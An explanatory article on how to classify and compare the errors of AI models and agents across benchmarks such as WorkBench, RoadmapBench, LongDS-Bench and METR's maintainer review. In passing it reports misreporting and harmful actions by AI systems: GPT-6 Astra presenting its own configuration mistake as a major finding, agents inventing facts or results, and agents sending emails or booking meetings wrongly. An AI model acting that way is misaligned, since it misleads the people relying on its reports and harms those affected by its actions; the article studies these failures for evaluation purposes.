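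The guide also has to specify which mistake counts when a run contains several. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to trace 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents back to the earliest mistake that led to the failure. In 88 of these runs, people had already marked the "decisive" mistake, whose correction would have avoided the failure. The two mistakes were the same step in only 40 runs. In 37 runs the earliest mistake came before the decisive one, usually because an agent acted on a wrong assumption already in the plan. The same run could therefore count as a planning error if the guide uses the earliest mistake and as a search error if it uses the decisive one.

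The choice of which failures to read also matters. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) introduced a taxonomy for accounting work and found that reasoning failures made up 59–79% of labeled failures in each of the three best models. The labeled failures came from low-scoring runs, so these shares may not hold for runs that narrowly missed a full score.

### Measuring agreement

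If two people apply the same guide to the same failures and often disagree, the categories are too vague to support a comparison between models. The simplest measure is the share of failures to which both give the same label, but some of that agreement is luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the two people assigned their labels independently, each using every category as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

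Suppose Ann and Ben label 100 failures as misread data or wrong tool calls:

| | Ben: misread data | Ben: wrong tool | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann: misread data | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Ann: wrong tool | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

They agree on 80 failures, so $p_o = 0.80$. Each labels 70% of the failures "misread data", so they would agree on $0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.58$ of the failures by chance. Kappa is $(0.80 - 0.58)/(1 - 0.58)$, or about 0.52, much lower than the raw agreement of 0.80.

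Similar raw agreement can mean more when there are more categories. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on long data analyses in which later questions build on earlier results. OpenAI's coding agent Codex assigned one main kind of error to each of 3,207 wrong answers. When three people relabeled 200 of them without seeing Codex's labels, they agreed with it on 81.5%, only slightly more often than Ann and Ben agree. But kappa was 0.75, because they would have agreed with Codex by chance on only about 25%.

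The people then checked another 200 labels, this time seeing Codex's answer and evidence. Agreement rose to 89% and kappa to 0.87, even though the researchers had deliberately included cases that were hard to tell apart. Seeing the label probably influenced the checkers, so the blind figure is the better guide to quality.

Judging why an answer is wrong is also harder than judging whether it is wrong. On the same benchmark, people and a grading model agreed on 93% of right-or-wrong decisions, with a kappa of 0.86.

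### Labels by people and by language models

Yu and colleagues sorted failures by hand and reached a kappa above 0.92. They did not use a language model because some of the failures were too new to appear in its training data, and they feared it would force those failures into familiar categories. But their method needed six people to sort 705 failures, so it is too slow for an evaluator who wants to compare every new model.

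Labeling by language model is much cheaper. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *RoadmapBench*, gave 13 models 115 tasks that each involve upgrading a real software project to its next version. Each task consists of several subtasks with their own tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the test results and instructions, and sometimes the code, for 3,603 failed subtasks and labeled each one, at a total cost of about $350. Experts checked 50 of the labels and agreed with the main category in 88% of cases. With so few checks, the true figure could be anywhere from 76% to 94%. (The paper also reports a kappa of 0.83, but that is for two people deciding whether the task or the model was at fault.)

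Labeling errors distort the counts of rare categories the most. Claude Opus 4.7 had 136 failed subtasks, and only five were labeled as code that didn't build. If one label in eight is wrong, about 16 of the other 131 failures are mislabeled, and if five of those are really build errors, the true number could be twice as high. The blind check in *LongDS-Bench* also suggests that labels for rare errors are less reliable. Its macro-F1 score, which gives rare kinds of error the same weight as common ones, was only 0.62.

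A bias in the labels matters less for comparisons if it affects both models equally. An evaluator should therefore use the same labeler and guide for both models, mix their failures together and hide which model produced each one. If the evaluator instead reuses last year's labels for the old model and has a newer judge label the new model's failures, the change of judge alone could produce an apparent trend.

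### One cause or several

RoadmapBench and LongDS-Bench assign one main cause to each failure, so the shares add up to 100%. But many failures have several causes. In 34 of their 95 runs, Wang and colleagues found a second, independent mistake that also contributed to the failure. Fixing only the main mistake might not have made those runs succeed.

Allowing several labels keeps this information, but the shares then add up to more than 100%, and a model can appear to make more kinds of mistakes simply because its runs are longer. Wang and colleagues also assigned symptom labels from an existing taxonomy, and each run received 2.9 of them on average. Even so, the labels left out much of what an engineer would need. "Incorrect verification" applied to 44 runs, which had started to go wrong in five different ways. In 16 an agent made a wrong decision, in another 16 it invented a fact or result,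 and the rest began with garbled handoffs between agents, misread observations or faulty instructions. (A language model assigned all these labels, and no human agreement check exists for them.)

One mistake can also cause many failures. In a RoadmapBench run by GPT-5.4, one wrong import statement made the whole project unusable and all five subtasks failed, so fixing that line could remove five failures from the count. Failures that spread from a shared build error make up 16% of all failures in the study and more than half of the build errors. LongDS-Bench has a separate category for answers that are wrong only because the agent built on an earlier wrong result, and this was the most common kind of error. Evaluators should report both the number of failures and the number of separate mistakes behind them.

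### Shares and counts

Suppose an old model fails 100 items, 20 of them because of reasoning errors, and its successor fails 20 items, 10 of them because of reasoning errors. The number of reasoning errors has halved, but their share of failures has grown from 20% to 50% because other errors fell faster, from 80 to 10. Someone who sees only pie charts of each model's failures could easily conclude that the new model reasons worse.

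The reports that Yu and colleagues collected contain a real case. From Llama 2 to Llama 3, the number of reports fell by 68%, and the share about wrong output more than doubled. Their percentages imply these counts:

| | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 87 (81%) | 21 (62%) |
| Wrong output | 15 (14%) | 10 (29%) |
| All reports | 107 | 34 |

Yu and colleagues describe a shift from getting the models to run toward getting them to behave correctly. This fairly describes what the remaining users complained about, but complaints about wrong output also fell from 15 to 10, though that drop could be chance.

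Even the counts don't show how often the models failed, because nobody knows how many people used each one or how many of those who hit a problem reported it. Llama 3 was also newer, so users had less time to report its failures. A benchmark avoids these issues because every model attempts the same items.

### Errors that hide other errors

A program that crashes on startup doesn't run long enough to give a wrong answer. This is called masking, where an early error hides a later one until the early one is fixed. When a model makes fewer early errors, its count of later errors can therefore rise even though it has not become worse at anything.

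The Qwen reports may be an example. Between Qwen and Qwen2.5, reports of wrong output rose from about 51 to 99, while the total hardly changed. More users may have got the model running and so could see its output, or more of them may have run compressed versions, which can garble text. Yu and colleagues did find that problems with data and number formats had become more common. The Qwen figures are less reliable than the Llama ones, because the totals for the two versions add up to 492 but the dataset contains only 449 Qwen reports.

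For Llama, reports caused by bugs in the software itself rose from about 5 to 9, even as the total number of reports fell by two thirds. Yu and colleagues attribute the rise to masking, meaning that once the easy configuration problems were gone, the remaining users were more likely to run into deeper bugs.

In RoadmapBench, the order of the stages is clearer. Code has to build before a test can find a missing function, and the function has to exist before it can behave incorrectly. The table compares the weakest model, Seed 2.0 Pro, with two successive versions of Claude Opus.

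| Failed subtasks | Seed 2.0 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code doesn't build | 194 (41%) | 25 (15%) | 5 (4%) |
| Function missing | 148 (31%) | 26 (16%) | 40 (29%) |
| Wrong interface | 31 (6%) | 12 (7%) | 3 (2%) |
| Code behaves incorrectly | 82 (17%) | 94 (58%) | 75 (55%) |
| Agent gave up or ran out of budget | 23 (5%) | 5 (3%) | 13 (10%) |
| Total | 478 | 162 | 136 |

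Incorrect behavior accounts for 82 of Seed's failures (17%) and 75 of Opus 4.7's (55%). Most of Seed's failed subtasks never reached the stage at which a test could check behavior, so the similar counts don't mean that the two models are equally good at writing code that behaves correctly.

A fairer measure divides the errors at a stage by the number of attempts that reached it. The published pass rates imply that Seed passed about 98 subtasks and Opus 4.7 about 317. Of the subtasks where the code got far enough to have its behavior tested, Seed therefore failed 82 of 180 (46%) and Opus 4.7 failed 75 of 392 (19%). The real difference is probably larger, since the subtasks on which Seed got that far were presumably the easier ones.

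From Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, build errors fell by four fifths and incorrect behavior by a fifth, but missing functions rose from 26 to 40. Some of those functions may already have been missing from Opus 4.6's work, where build errors kept the tests from detecting it. An evaluator could check by repairing the build errors and running the tests again. This wouldn't explain the whole increase if Opus 4.7 also left out functions for which Opus 4.6 had written code, and the totals don't show whether it did. Each model attempted each task only once, so part of the change may also be noise.

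### Categories that go out of date

People write taxonomies by reading the failures of the models they have, so later models can fail in ways the list doesn't include. The labeler then has to put the new kind of failure in the nearest existing category, and the counts don't show that it is new.

LongDS-Bench took its general categories, such as coding, planning and statistical reasoning, from an existing framework for data analysis and added three for long sessions: forgetting earlier information, using the wrong version of an earlier result, and building on an earlier wrong answer. These three covered between 52% and 69% of each model's failures, so the original list would have put more than half of the failures under headings that didn't describe them.

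Wang and colleagues found a missing category by accident. One of their two collections includes 58 runs by a team of agents called Magentic-One. In 26 of these, the model provider's content filter rejected a request and stopped the agent in charge. In 25 of the 26, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The existing labels had no category for this, and in 21 cases they attributed the failure to an agent other than the one that was stopped. A simple text search found these crashes, so the result doesn't depend on anyone's judgment.

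An evaluator who reuses an older list, such as the six error categories of the office-work benchmark WorkBench, should add an "other" category and watch its size. If that category grows, the evaluator needs to revise the list and relabel the old model's failures too. Otherwise, any new category will show no failures for the old model, and the problem will wrongly appear to be new.

### Repairing one kind of error

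Counting the errors of one kind doesn't show how much a model would gain from avoiding them. Suppose an agent fails 40 of 100 tasks: 15 because of a build error alone, 15 because of faulty reasoning alone, and 10 because of a build error followed by faulty reasoning. A labeler who records only the first error in each task will count 25 build errors and 15 reasoning errors. But fixing every build error would make only 15 more tasks succeed, because the other 10 would still fail from faulty reasoning. Fixing every reasoning error would also add 15 successes, and fixing both kinds would add all 40.

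Researchers in computer vision have used artificial repairs to measure such effects for more than a decade. An object detector draws boxes around the objects in a picture and names them. *Diagnosing Error in Object Detectors* (Hoiem, Chodpathumwan and Dai, 2012) measured how much a detector's score would improve without particular kinds of false detections. *TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020) turned the idea into a general tool. It distinguishes six kinds of error: a wrong name, a badly placed box, both at once, a duplicate, a box around mere background, and a missed object. For each kind $k$, the program corrects only those errors and calculates the score again:

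$$\Delta_k = S_{\text{with } k \text{ repaired}} - S.$$

It starts from the detector's original output for each repair. If the repairs accumulated instead, the apparent importance of each kind of error would depend on the order of the repairs. As in the example with the agent, the separate gains don't have to add up to the total possible gain.

This works well for detectors because their output is a list of boxes, and changing one box doesn't affect the others. If an evaluator corrects an agent's third step, everything after it may change, so the agent has to continue from there, preferably several times. LongDS-Bench would suit this experiment because it has reference code for every question. An evaluator could replace a wrong intermediate result with the correct one and count how many later answers become correct.

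LongDS-Bench ran a cruder test, erasing GPT-5.4's stored variables and results once in the middle of each task but leaving the conversation intact. Accuracy on the later questions rose slightly in tasks that had been going badly or moderately well, and fell substantially in those that had been going well. Faulty stored results probably cause some of the errors in weak runs, but the experiment can't show how many, because erasing everything also removes correct results.

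### Severe errors in image recognition

Before language models became the main subject of evaluation, much of this work concerned ImageNet, a collection of photographs for image classifiers to sort into 1,000 categories. Many of the best classifiers' remaining errors were questionable. For example, a photograph might show both a desk and a laptop, but the answer key would accept only one. After experts sorted the remaining mistakes of two models by hand, Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2023) automated the process in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* and applied it to more than 900 models.

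Their program looks for a mild explanation of each mistake, such as the named object also being in the picture, the two categories overlapping, or the model confusing close relatives like two breeds of dog. Mistakes without such an explanation count as severe. Across models with different designs, sizes and training data, overall accuracy strongly predicted the mix of errors, and the proportion of severe errors fell markedly as accuracy rose.

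But the severity of an error is different from the difficulty of the item. Mistaking a truck for a fish is a severe error on an easy picture, while confusing two breeds of terrier is a mild error on a hard one. The ImageNet result is therefore compatible with the idea that failures on easy items disappear first.

It is also weak evidence about today's agents, which work through many steps and can fail in ways that image categories don't cover. In *RoadmapBench*, the overall score is a much poorer guide to the mix of errors. GPT-5.4 passed 55% of subtasks, while DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.1 each passed 51%, but missing functions made up 36% of GPT-5.4's failures, compared with 16% of DeepSeek V4 Pro's and 17% of GLM-5.1's. GPT-5.4 sometimes explored a project at length and never started writing code.

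### Finding categories automatically

Instead of writing a list in advance, an evaluator can let a program search for failures and group them. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PROBELLM*, start with questions from existing benchmarks. A language model writes new questions with checkable answers, using web search and Python to get the answers right, and another model grades the responses of the model under test. The program either moves to a new topic or writes variations on an earlier question. To choose which question $v$ to build on next, it computes

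$$\frac{E(v)}{N(v)} + \beta\sqrt{\frac{\log N(u)}{N(v)}},$$

where $N(v)$ is the number of questions it has already derived from $v$, $E(v)$ is how many of those the model got wrong, and $N(u)$ is the same total for the question $u$ from which $v$ itself came. The first term favors questions that have led to many failures, and the second favors those that the program has hardly explored. The constant $\beta$ sets the balance.

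After the search, a language model describes the error in each failure. The program converts each question and its description into a single list of numbers, so that similar failures lie close together, and looks for dense clusters. Finally, a language model compares typical failures in each cluster with borderline ones and with similar questions that the tested model answered correctly, then names the cluster. The comparison with correctly answered questions helps it avoid descriptions that are too broad.

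Huang and colleagues applied the method to successive models from two companies:

| Model | Wrong answers in the search | Clusters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 75% | 16 |
| GPT-4o mini | 63% | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36% | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 29% | 5 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 81% | 16 |
| Mistral 7B (May 2024) | 78% | 20 |
| Ministral 8B | 74% | 19 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 57% | 16 |

The paper interprets the fall from 16 clusters to 5 as a sign that newer OpenAI models have eliminated whole categories of failure. However, a model that fails less often also leaves fewer failures to group. With the paper's usual 100 questions from each of the four benchmarks, GPT-3.5 would have about 300 failures and GPT-5.2 about 115. That is 5.3 clusters per 100 failures for GPT-3.5 and 4.4 for GPT-5.2, a small difference. Testing whether the variety of failures shrank would require drawing the same number of failures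 from each model before grouping them.

The number of clusters also depends on which model writes the questions. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Llama 3.3 wrote them, GPT-5.2 had 10 clusters instead of 5. The Mistral models ended with as many clusters as they started with, even though their share of wrong answers fell from 81% to 57%. In the five models for which Huang and colleagues report this figure, 32% to 51% of cases belonged to no cluster.

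Some clusters seem to be topics rather than kinds of error. One GPT-5.2 cluster covers hyperfine splitting, a specialized subject in spectroscopy. Huang and colleagues take it as an example of failures becoming confined to narrow scientific fields. A developer can learn from such a name which subject the model fails in, but not whether it lacks a fact, misreads the question or makes an arithmetic mistake.

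The 29% for GPT-5.2 measures how easily this search finds failures, and isn't a benchmark error rate either. The program keeps returning to questions that produce failures, so it finds more of them than a random selection would. Each model also faces different questions, because the search adapts to that model's weaknesses. The drop from 75% to 29% is good evidence that failures became harder to find, but the 29% isn't an estimate of how often GPT-5.2 will be wrong on ordinary questions.

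Questions with wrong reference answers are another problem, especially for strong models. Human reviewers judged about 94% of the reference answers to be correct. If the other 6% are wrong and GPT-5.2 answers those questions correctly, they account for about a fifth of its apparent failures. The search could make this worse, because a question with a wrong reference answer looks like a good place to find more failures.

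## Which kinds of error went away between 2024 and 2026

WorkBench is one of the few benchmarks to publish a list of errors and later revisit it. Its 690 tasks take place in a simulated company with a calendar, an inbox, website statistics, a customer database and a project board. An agent has 26 tools for reading and changing these records, and up to 20 steps per task. A program compares the final state of the records with the correct one, so the agent can take any route and fix mistakes along the way.

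In March 2024, the best agent, which used GPT-4, completed 43% of WorkBench tasks. *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) tested 24 models in June 2026, and the best, Claude Fable 5, completed 97.7%. The share of tasks with a harmful side effect, such as an email sent to the wrong person, fell from 26% to 1.9%.

### The six errors of 2024

Styles and Miller checked whether today's best models still make the six most common errors from the original study. They also changed the harness and some of the tasks and tools, which matters for three of the six.

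| Error in 2024 | State in 2026 | Changes to the test that may have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls in the wrong format | Eliminated | The harness no longer reads tool calls out of free text |
| Email to the wrong address | Almost eliminated | None reported |
| No free calendar slot found | Eliminated | None reported |
| Wrong event updated | Eliminated | None reported |
| Retrieved data misread | Reduced | Some misleading instructions corrected |
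| Search used incorrectly | Reduced | One search tool returns up to 200 results instead of 5 |

The format errors came from ReAct, a method in which the model writes its reasoning and its next action as ordinary text and the harness has to find the tool call in it. The new harness uses the tool-calling interfaces that AI companies now provide. Many of these rely on constrained decoding, which lets the model choose only words that keep the call valid. Styles and Miller also credit training in tool use, but with constrained decoding even a model without that training could hardly produce a malformed call.

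Models used to get email addresses wrong because they imitated the pattern of the sample address in the email tool's description, name@example.com, instead of looking up the real address. The best models now look it up, although GPT-5.5 sent one email to an "@example" address.

"Eliminated" is hard to interpret because Styles and Miller don't give a rate for any category in either year or say how many tasks gave a model the chance to make each error. A model that had 100 chances to update the wrong event and never did could still have a true error rate as high as 3%. The uncertainty is larger than that because the tasks come from templates, ten to a template, so 100 chances might amount to ten situations with the names and dates changed.

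### An error that the best models still make

In one WorkBench task, the agent has to create a task for a colleague and schedule a meeting if the number of engaged users has grown by a larger percentage since Friday than average session duration has. Claude Opus 4.8 calculated the percentage growth in users but compared it with the latest session duration, a length of time, instead of the growth in session duration.

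In the published example, engaged users had grown by 0%, and the correct response was to create the task and the meeting. Session duration must therefore have fallen. If it fell from 12 minutes to 10, for example, the change was −17%, and the agent should act because 0 is more than −17. A model that instead compares 0 with the duration of 10 minutes concludes that it should do nothing.

This mistake often goes unnoticed because the grader checks only the final records. When session duration has grown faster than the number of users, the right response is to do nothing, and a model that compares the wrong numbers will usually do nothing too, so it passes. The number of failed tasks therefore understates how often models misread data in this way.

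Two more of the remaining errors are small misjudgments in otherwise competent work. In one, the model is told to book a meeting with a colleague if he has overdue tasks. He has none, but two are due that day, and the model books the meeting anyway. In the other, a calendar search returns five events, the maximum, and the model assumes there are no others, even though the tool's description states the limit.

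### How much of the gain came from the models

Between the two studies, Styles and Miller corrected tasks that were unfair to the agent. For example, all ten tasks that consisted of sending an email displayed line breaks as a code, and an agent that copied the text faithfully failed every one. Another task required the agent to postpone a meeting to a time that broke the rule against meetings after 6 pm, and an agent that rightly refused got no credit. The corrections changed the wording or answer key of 56 tasks. Including other changes to what counts as a pass, they affected about 90 to 95 tasks.

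To measure the effect, Styles and Miller scored GPT-4 on both versions. It passed 49% of the old tasks and 57% of the corrected ones. The model was the same, so the eight-point gain reflects a fairer test. The 49% is itself six points higher than the 43% published in 2024. They don't explain this difference, but a change of harness could account for it.

The two headline figures differ by 55 points, but the gain is about 41 points if GPT-4's starting score is taken as 57%. The correction matters less when progress is measured by failures. The failure rate fell from 43% to 2.3% on the corrected tasks, a drop of about 95%.

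The older models' results in the 2026 runs also show that the new harness was far from sufficient. GPT-3.5-turbo completed 31% of the corrected tasks with it, and GPT-4-turbo completed 61%. Later OpenAI models did not improve steadily. GPT-5 completed 84%, but its successor, GPT-5.1, completed only 60%. Most of the drop came from failures without side effects, which rose from 3% to 22% of tasks, while harmful failures rose from 13% to 18%.

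Memorization is harder to rule out. The tasks and answers have been on a public website since 2024, and there is no private set to compare them with. Styles and Miller therefore advise treating the gain as an upper limit on real progress.

### Fewer harmful failures, but a larger share of them

Every WorkBench task ends as a success, a harmless failure or a failure with a harmful side effect. The published rates give this breakdown:

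| | GPT-4 (2024) | Claude Fable 5 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | 43% | 97.7% |
| Failed without harm | 31% | 0.4% |
| Failed with a harmful side effect | 26% | 1.9% |
| Harmful share of all failures | 46% | 81% |

Fable 5 failed 16 tasks and did harm in 13 of them, whereas GPT-4 did harm in about 180. Harmful failures fell by 93%, but harmless ones fell by 99%, so most of the remaining failures are harmful. Styles and Miller write that the strongest agents "now fail almost entirely in harmless ways", which contradicts their own table. Among the other leading models, harmful side effects make up about two thirds of Opus 4.8's failures and three quarters of GPT-5.5's.

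A plausible reason is that an agent can't do any damage if it can't produce a valid tool call. Once the format errors were gone, nearly every agent could act, and its remaining mistakes were wrong actions. The drop from 393 failures to 16 matters most to someone who checks each result, while the 13 harmful actions, about one in every 53 tasks, matter more to someone who wants to leave the agent unsupervised.

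Models with similar completion rates can differ in how often they cause harm. GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5 all completed between 69% and 71% of the tasks, but their rates of harmful side effects were 15%, 19% and 21%, respectively.

### Facts a model never stored and facts it can't recall

WorkBench agents can look up everything they need, but a model that answers from memory can fail either because it never learned a fact or because it learned the fact and can't recall it when asked. The wrong answer looks the same in both cases. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to distinguish them without access to the model's internals.

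The study uses 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with ten questions about each. One fact is that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. To test whether a model has stored a fact, the study shows it the article up to the point where the answer would appear, and asks it to continue the text or answer a question about the missing part. To test recall, the study uses four questions without the article. Two are about where Oasis first played, and two reverse the direction and are about which band first played at the Boardwalk.

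Each model answers every question eight times. If $c_q$ answers to question $q$ are correct and $i_q$ are incorrect, the question's grade is

$$g(q) = \frac{c_q}{c_q + i_q}.$$

A fact counts as stored if its grade is above 0.5 on at least one of the two storage tests, and as known if its grade is above 0.5 on all four recall questions. The storage tests run without "thinking", the text in which a model reasons before it answers, so that the model can't work out the answer from other facts. The recall questions run both with and without thinking.

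The strongest of the 13 models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26–34% of all facts without thinking and 11–12% with thinking. Even for GPT-5.2, which had stored somewhat fewer facts, more than 70% of the errors involved facts it had stored.

Larger models have fewer missing facts. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that were neither stored nor known fell from 85% in the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, to 23% in the largest, with 27 billion. Recall failures became more common as model size increased, reaching 33% of all facts even with thinking. Part of this increase occurred because larger models had stored more facts that they could then fail to recall, while the smallest model had stored at most 15% of the facts.

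The definitions exaggerate the contrast between storage and recall. A model needs to pass only one of two tests to count as having stored a fact, but has to pass all four to count as knowing it. If the tests were independent and a model had a 90% chance of passing each one, it would seem to have stored $1 - 0.1^2 = 99\%$ of the facts and to know $0.9^4 = 66\%$, even though it was equally good at both kinds of test. Results for the same fact are related, which makes the distortion smaller, but the gap between 95% and 70% still overstates the difference.

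The reversed questions provide evidence that doesn't depend on this asymmetry. Without thinking, GPT-5 could answer the questions in the article's direction for 83% of the facts it had stored, and the reversed ones for 74%. When the 13 models could choose from four options, the reversed questions were no harder for any of them, and easier for nine. So the models often recognize an answer they can't produce, which is hard to explain if the fact is missing.

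Rare facts make a weaker case. Gemini 3 Pro stored 99.5% of facts from the most visited pages and 94.5% of facts from the least visited ones. It recalled 84.6% and 63.3% of those stored facts, respectively. Calderon and colleagues conclude that rare facts are stored but hard to recall, and most errors on rare facts are indeed recall errors. But whether rarity affects recall more than storage depends on the scale. In percentage points, the gap is larger for recall (21 points, compared with 5 for storage). However, rarity multiplies storage failures by 11, from 0.5% to 5.5%, and recall failures by only 2.4, and the log-odds also differ more for storage.

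Thinking helped most with facts the model had already stored. In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that they couldn't recall directly, but at most 20% of the facts they hadn't stored. Calderon and colleagues infer from this that thinking helps a model retrieve facts it has stored, because the questions need no chain of reasoning. Another explanation is that many stored facts were near misses, with three of the four questions already right, so any small improvement would be enough to recover them.

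The study compares large models with small ones rather than 2024 models with 2026 models. It also covers only Wikipedia, which developers are especially likely to include in training data. But it does show that, for this kind of question, storing more facts would remove only a small part of the errors the best models still make.

### Code that passes the tests but not the review

SWE-bench Verified checks only whether a code change passes the tests, but people who run software projects require more than that. In a March 2026 study, METR had four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects review 296 proposed code changes written by five AI models. The models range from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in mid-2024, to Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in the second half of 2025.

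The maintainers did not know whether a patch came from a model or a person. They gave a main reason for each rejection: the patch didn't solve the problem, it broke other code, or its code was poor, for example too long or inconsistent with the project's conventions. METR counted patches that failed the automatic tests as rejected. This seems fair, because in a small check covering 27 reported problems, maintainers would have accepted a failing patch for only one problem.

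Maintainers also disagree with each other and with their past decisions. To measure this, METR had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years earlier, and they accepted only 68%. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% becomes 50%.

After this adjustment, the acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points lower than the pass rate on the tests, with a standard error of 2.7. METR's figures imply an average acceptance rate of about 33% and an average pass rate of about 58%. The standard error leaves out the uncertainty about the human baseline, which is considerable with only 47 patches. A 95% Wilson interval for the baseline runs from 54% to 80%, and over that range the gap would still be about 16 to 29 points.

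METR also tracked how the failures changed from one Claude model to the next. The counts in this table are out of 95 tasks.

| Step | Patches that passed the tests | Change in the failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet | 30 to 51 | Many more patches accepted, but also more that passed the tests without working properly |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4 | 51 to 60 | Acceptance hardly rose; many failed tests gave way to working code of poor quality |
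| Claude Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5 | 60 to 63 | Mainly better code quality |

The score is misleading for the last two steps. Opus 4 passed the tests on nine more tasks than its predecessor, but maintainers would have accepted few additional patches. Sonnet 4.5 passed only three more than Opus 4, and most of its improvement was in something the tests don't measure. GPT-5 passed 61, about as many as these two, but wrote much lower-quality code than the Claude models.

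Maintainer acceptance also seemed to improve 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores. This finding is weak because its standard error is 5.5 points and it changes with the choice of data. Counting only the models that led the field at release, which excludes GPT-5, shrinks the difference to 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, so it could easily be zero or negative. Acceptance rose over 20 points a year more slowly than the scores in two of the three projects, but it rose faster than the scores in the third, scikit-learn.

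The adjustment for human patches affects this result too. Without it, acceptance improved 15.5 points a year more slowly than test scores, a clearly significant difference (standard error 4.6). Together, the two versions imply that test scores rose by about 28 points a year and adjusted acceptance by about 18. Relative to their average levels, adjusted acceptance grew slightly faster, by 55% a year compared with 49%. The study is strong evidence that the tests miss a large class of failures, but it doesn't settle whether that class is shrinking more slowly than the others.

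METR doesn't interpret the rejections as a limit on what the models can do. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR expects better instructions to solve many of the quality problems. The newest model tested was Sonnet 4.5, and nobody has repeated the study with a model such as Claude Opus 5, which passes 97% of the benchmark.

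### Work judged by an employer's standard

Epoch AI has tested models on its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October round in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models received 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centers, and study design. Each model had a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would have. It got one attempt per task and no help.

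Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements that Epoch AI would set for an employee. They warn that these may have been the easier requirements. For instance, models could come up with promising research ideas but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

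GPT-6 Astra turned a small technical mistake into a serious error of judgment when it ran a pilot experiment on other models. It gave the models too little room to respond, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. That mistake would take a minute to correct, but GPT-6 Astra reported the missing answers as a major finding about what the models could do. If each failure had only one label, this one would count as either a wrong setting or a wrong conclusion, and only the wrong conclusion would mislead a reader of the report.

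Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's style but still produced a chart too crowded to read easily, while a human designer made a simple one. This kind of design failure is hard to test for automatically. The leading models generally did best on well-defined tasks such as programming and data analysis, but the open-weight models struggled even with those.

Epoch AI removed a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 can usually do it acceptably in one try. The company now partly automates that step. The published average therefore leaves out a failure that went away. If evaluators keep removing tasks that models have mastered, the average can stay flat while the number of tasks AI can do keeps growing.

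A second round followed in November. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the two highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

A rise on the index was therefore not enough to meet that standard. Fable 5.1 had an index of 166 in October, and *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives 174 for Fable 5.2, a record at the time.

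Averages over so few tasks are also rough. If 11 tasks count equally, each is worth about nine points, so two bad attempts can lower the average by up to 18. Even on a larger test, a model can rank first overall and still have a serious weakness in one field. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 fields such as chip design, finance and law, but calls it bad at software engineering.

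### Interface, training or grading

An interface change can immediately remove a kind of error, in old models as well as new ones. The malformed tool calls on WorkBench are the clearest case. Such a gain happens only once, so a forecaster who includes it in a trend line will wrongly expect it to continue. Similarly, raising the limit on search results removed some of the situations in which models made an error, but they still make that error with the other search tools.

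Training is the most likely reason that models stopped inventing email addresses, updating the wrong event and missing free calendar slots, because Styles and Miller report no change to the test that would have made these errors less common. They didn't test this directly, and a model that had memorized the tasks would also stop making these errors. An evaluator could check for memorization by writing new tasks from the same templates and giving them to old and new models in the same harness.

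Thinking is a mixture of the two. Companies train models to do it, but a user can switch it on or off, and the model stores the same facts either way. Whether thinking fixes a recall failure therefore depends on how much computing time someone is willing to pay for. In the strongest models, 10–20% of the facts that Calderon and colleagues tested were available only with thinking.

Failures that a grader doesn't detect may be no harder to fix than those it does. Code quality improved from Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5 even though the tests gave no credit for it, and METR expects that better instructions would improve it further. But a developer who watches only the test score can't tell whether such failures are becoming more or less common.

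Tests with human judges can detect them, and they still leave a lot of room for improvement. The Remote Labor Index consists of real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and web apps, and human evaluators decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as a paid professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the benchmark came out and on 15.8% in the latest results. Newer models and better harnesses arrived together, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Three of the newer models also appear in the WorkBench study:

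| | WorkBench | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.9% | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.2% | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 97.7% | 15.8% |

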